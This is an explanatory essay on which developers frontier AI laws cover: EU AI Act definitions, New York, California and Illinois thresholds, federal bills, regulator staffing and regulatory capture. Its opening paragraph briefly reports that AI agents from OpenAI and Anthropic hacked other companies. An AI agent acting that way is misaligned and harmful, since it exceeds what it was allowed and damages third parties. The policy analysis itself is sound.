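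Even a developer inside the regulator's territory can dispute whether a rule applies to it. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) attributes the likely difficulty to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves a gap for models still under test.

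### Whom the American laws cover

American state laws on advanced AI bind very few companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All these developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also register and publish a safety framework.

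California's current law, SB 53, uses the same two thresholds. The Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and focuses on large frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

Epoch AI lists only two models estimated above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it calls the second estimate speculative. Several other models on the list have no numerical estimate and may also have exceeded that threshold, and newer models certainly add to the total. New York's law names no companies, but Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among those that register.

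The thresholds may also cover some downstream modifiers. Huxiu reports that California counts the computation spent on retraining towards a model's total. A company that retrained a very large open model could therefore exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, even if its own retraining used little computation. Its revenue would probably be too low for the heavier duties to apply.

The three main federal proposals of late 2026 also target frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI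 companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. None is law, and none would override stricter state rules. Some of these ideas are practical because there are few developers, since no government could place evaluators inside every company that uses AI.

Even a regulator that oversees few companies needs staff. New York's oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new office can register a handful of developers, but it will need specialists to judge the quality of their safety frameworks, and the developers want to hire the same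 people.

### Influence over the regulator

When a regulator closely supervises a few large companies, those companies have a good opportunity to influence it. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators, which then serve the industries' interests.

An outsider may find it hard to tell regulatory capture from competent supervision. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent its August safety questions to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. Those providers may not have needed a formal letter, but it could also mean that companies with better access faced fewer formal demands.

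Regulators also rely on developers' criteria and decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that although the AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier" or as compliance. Developers also decide when they have tested enough, and the law doesn't require them to disclose that as a decision. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would leave developers free to make them but let others see and compare them. In New York, by contrast, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny. Some secrecy makes sense, because a report might explain how to repeat an attack. But if the state published nothing, outsiders couldn't check whether it had acted on the reports.

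Hacker and colleagues expect less regulatory capture among deployers than among developers. Deployers compete with one another in many industries, so they don't share a single interest in lenient enforcement, and a firm that obeys the rules has a reason to report a rival that doesn't. This is plausible for small software firms, but less so for the largest banks, which have plenty of influence over their regulators. Deployers can also counterbalance developers, because they benefit from safer models. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream companies to report problems. A law that puts most duties on developers can therefore still use reports from the thousands of firms downstream.

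Large developers may also welcome costly rules, because the cost is harder for smaller rivals to bear. Size thresholds remove much of that advantage. A start-up with $50 million in revenue doesn't have to register in New York or publish a framework, however large its model is. But the revenue test also exempts a company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing, even though it could easily afford to do both. Thresholds also don't limit large developers' influence over the rules, since the companies they cover have the most reason to shape the rules and the most money to do it.

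The computing thresholds also have a practical weakness, since they rely on figures the companies report themselves (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Because outside estimates are off by a factor of two or more, a regulator could not easily challenge a developer that reported training its model with slightly less than 10^26 operations.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its conservative and aggressive scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers could keep the number small by tying the threshold to the largest current model. Epoch expects only about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the computation of that year's largest. But a model that could help someone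 build a weapon in 2027 will be just as dangerous in 2030, when many more companies may be able to train one like it. Raising the threshold as models grow would exempt those companies, while keeping it fixed would leave the regulator with far more than 20 developers to supervise.
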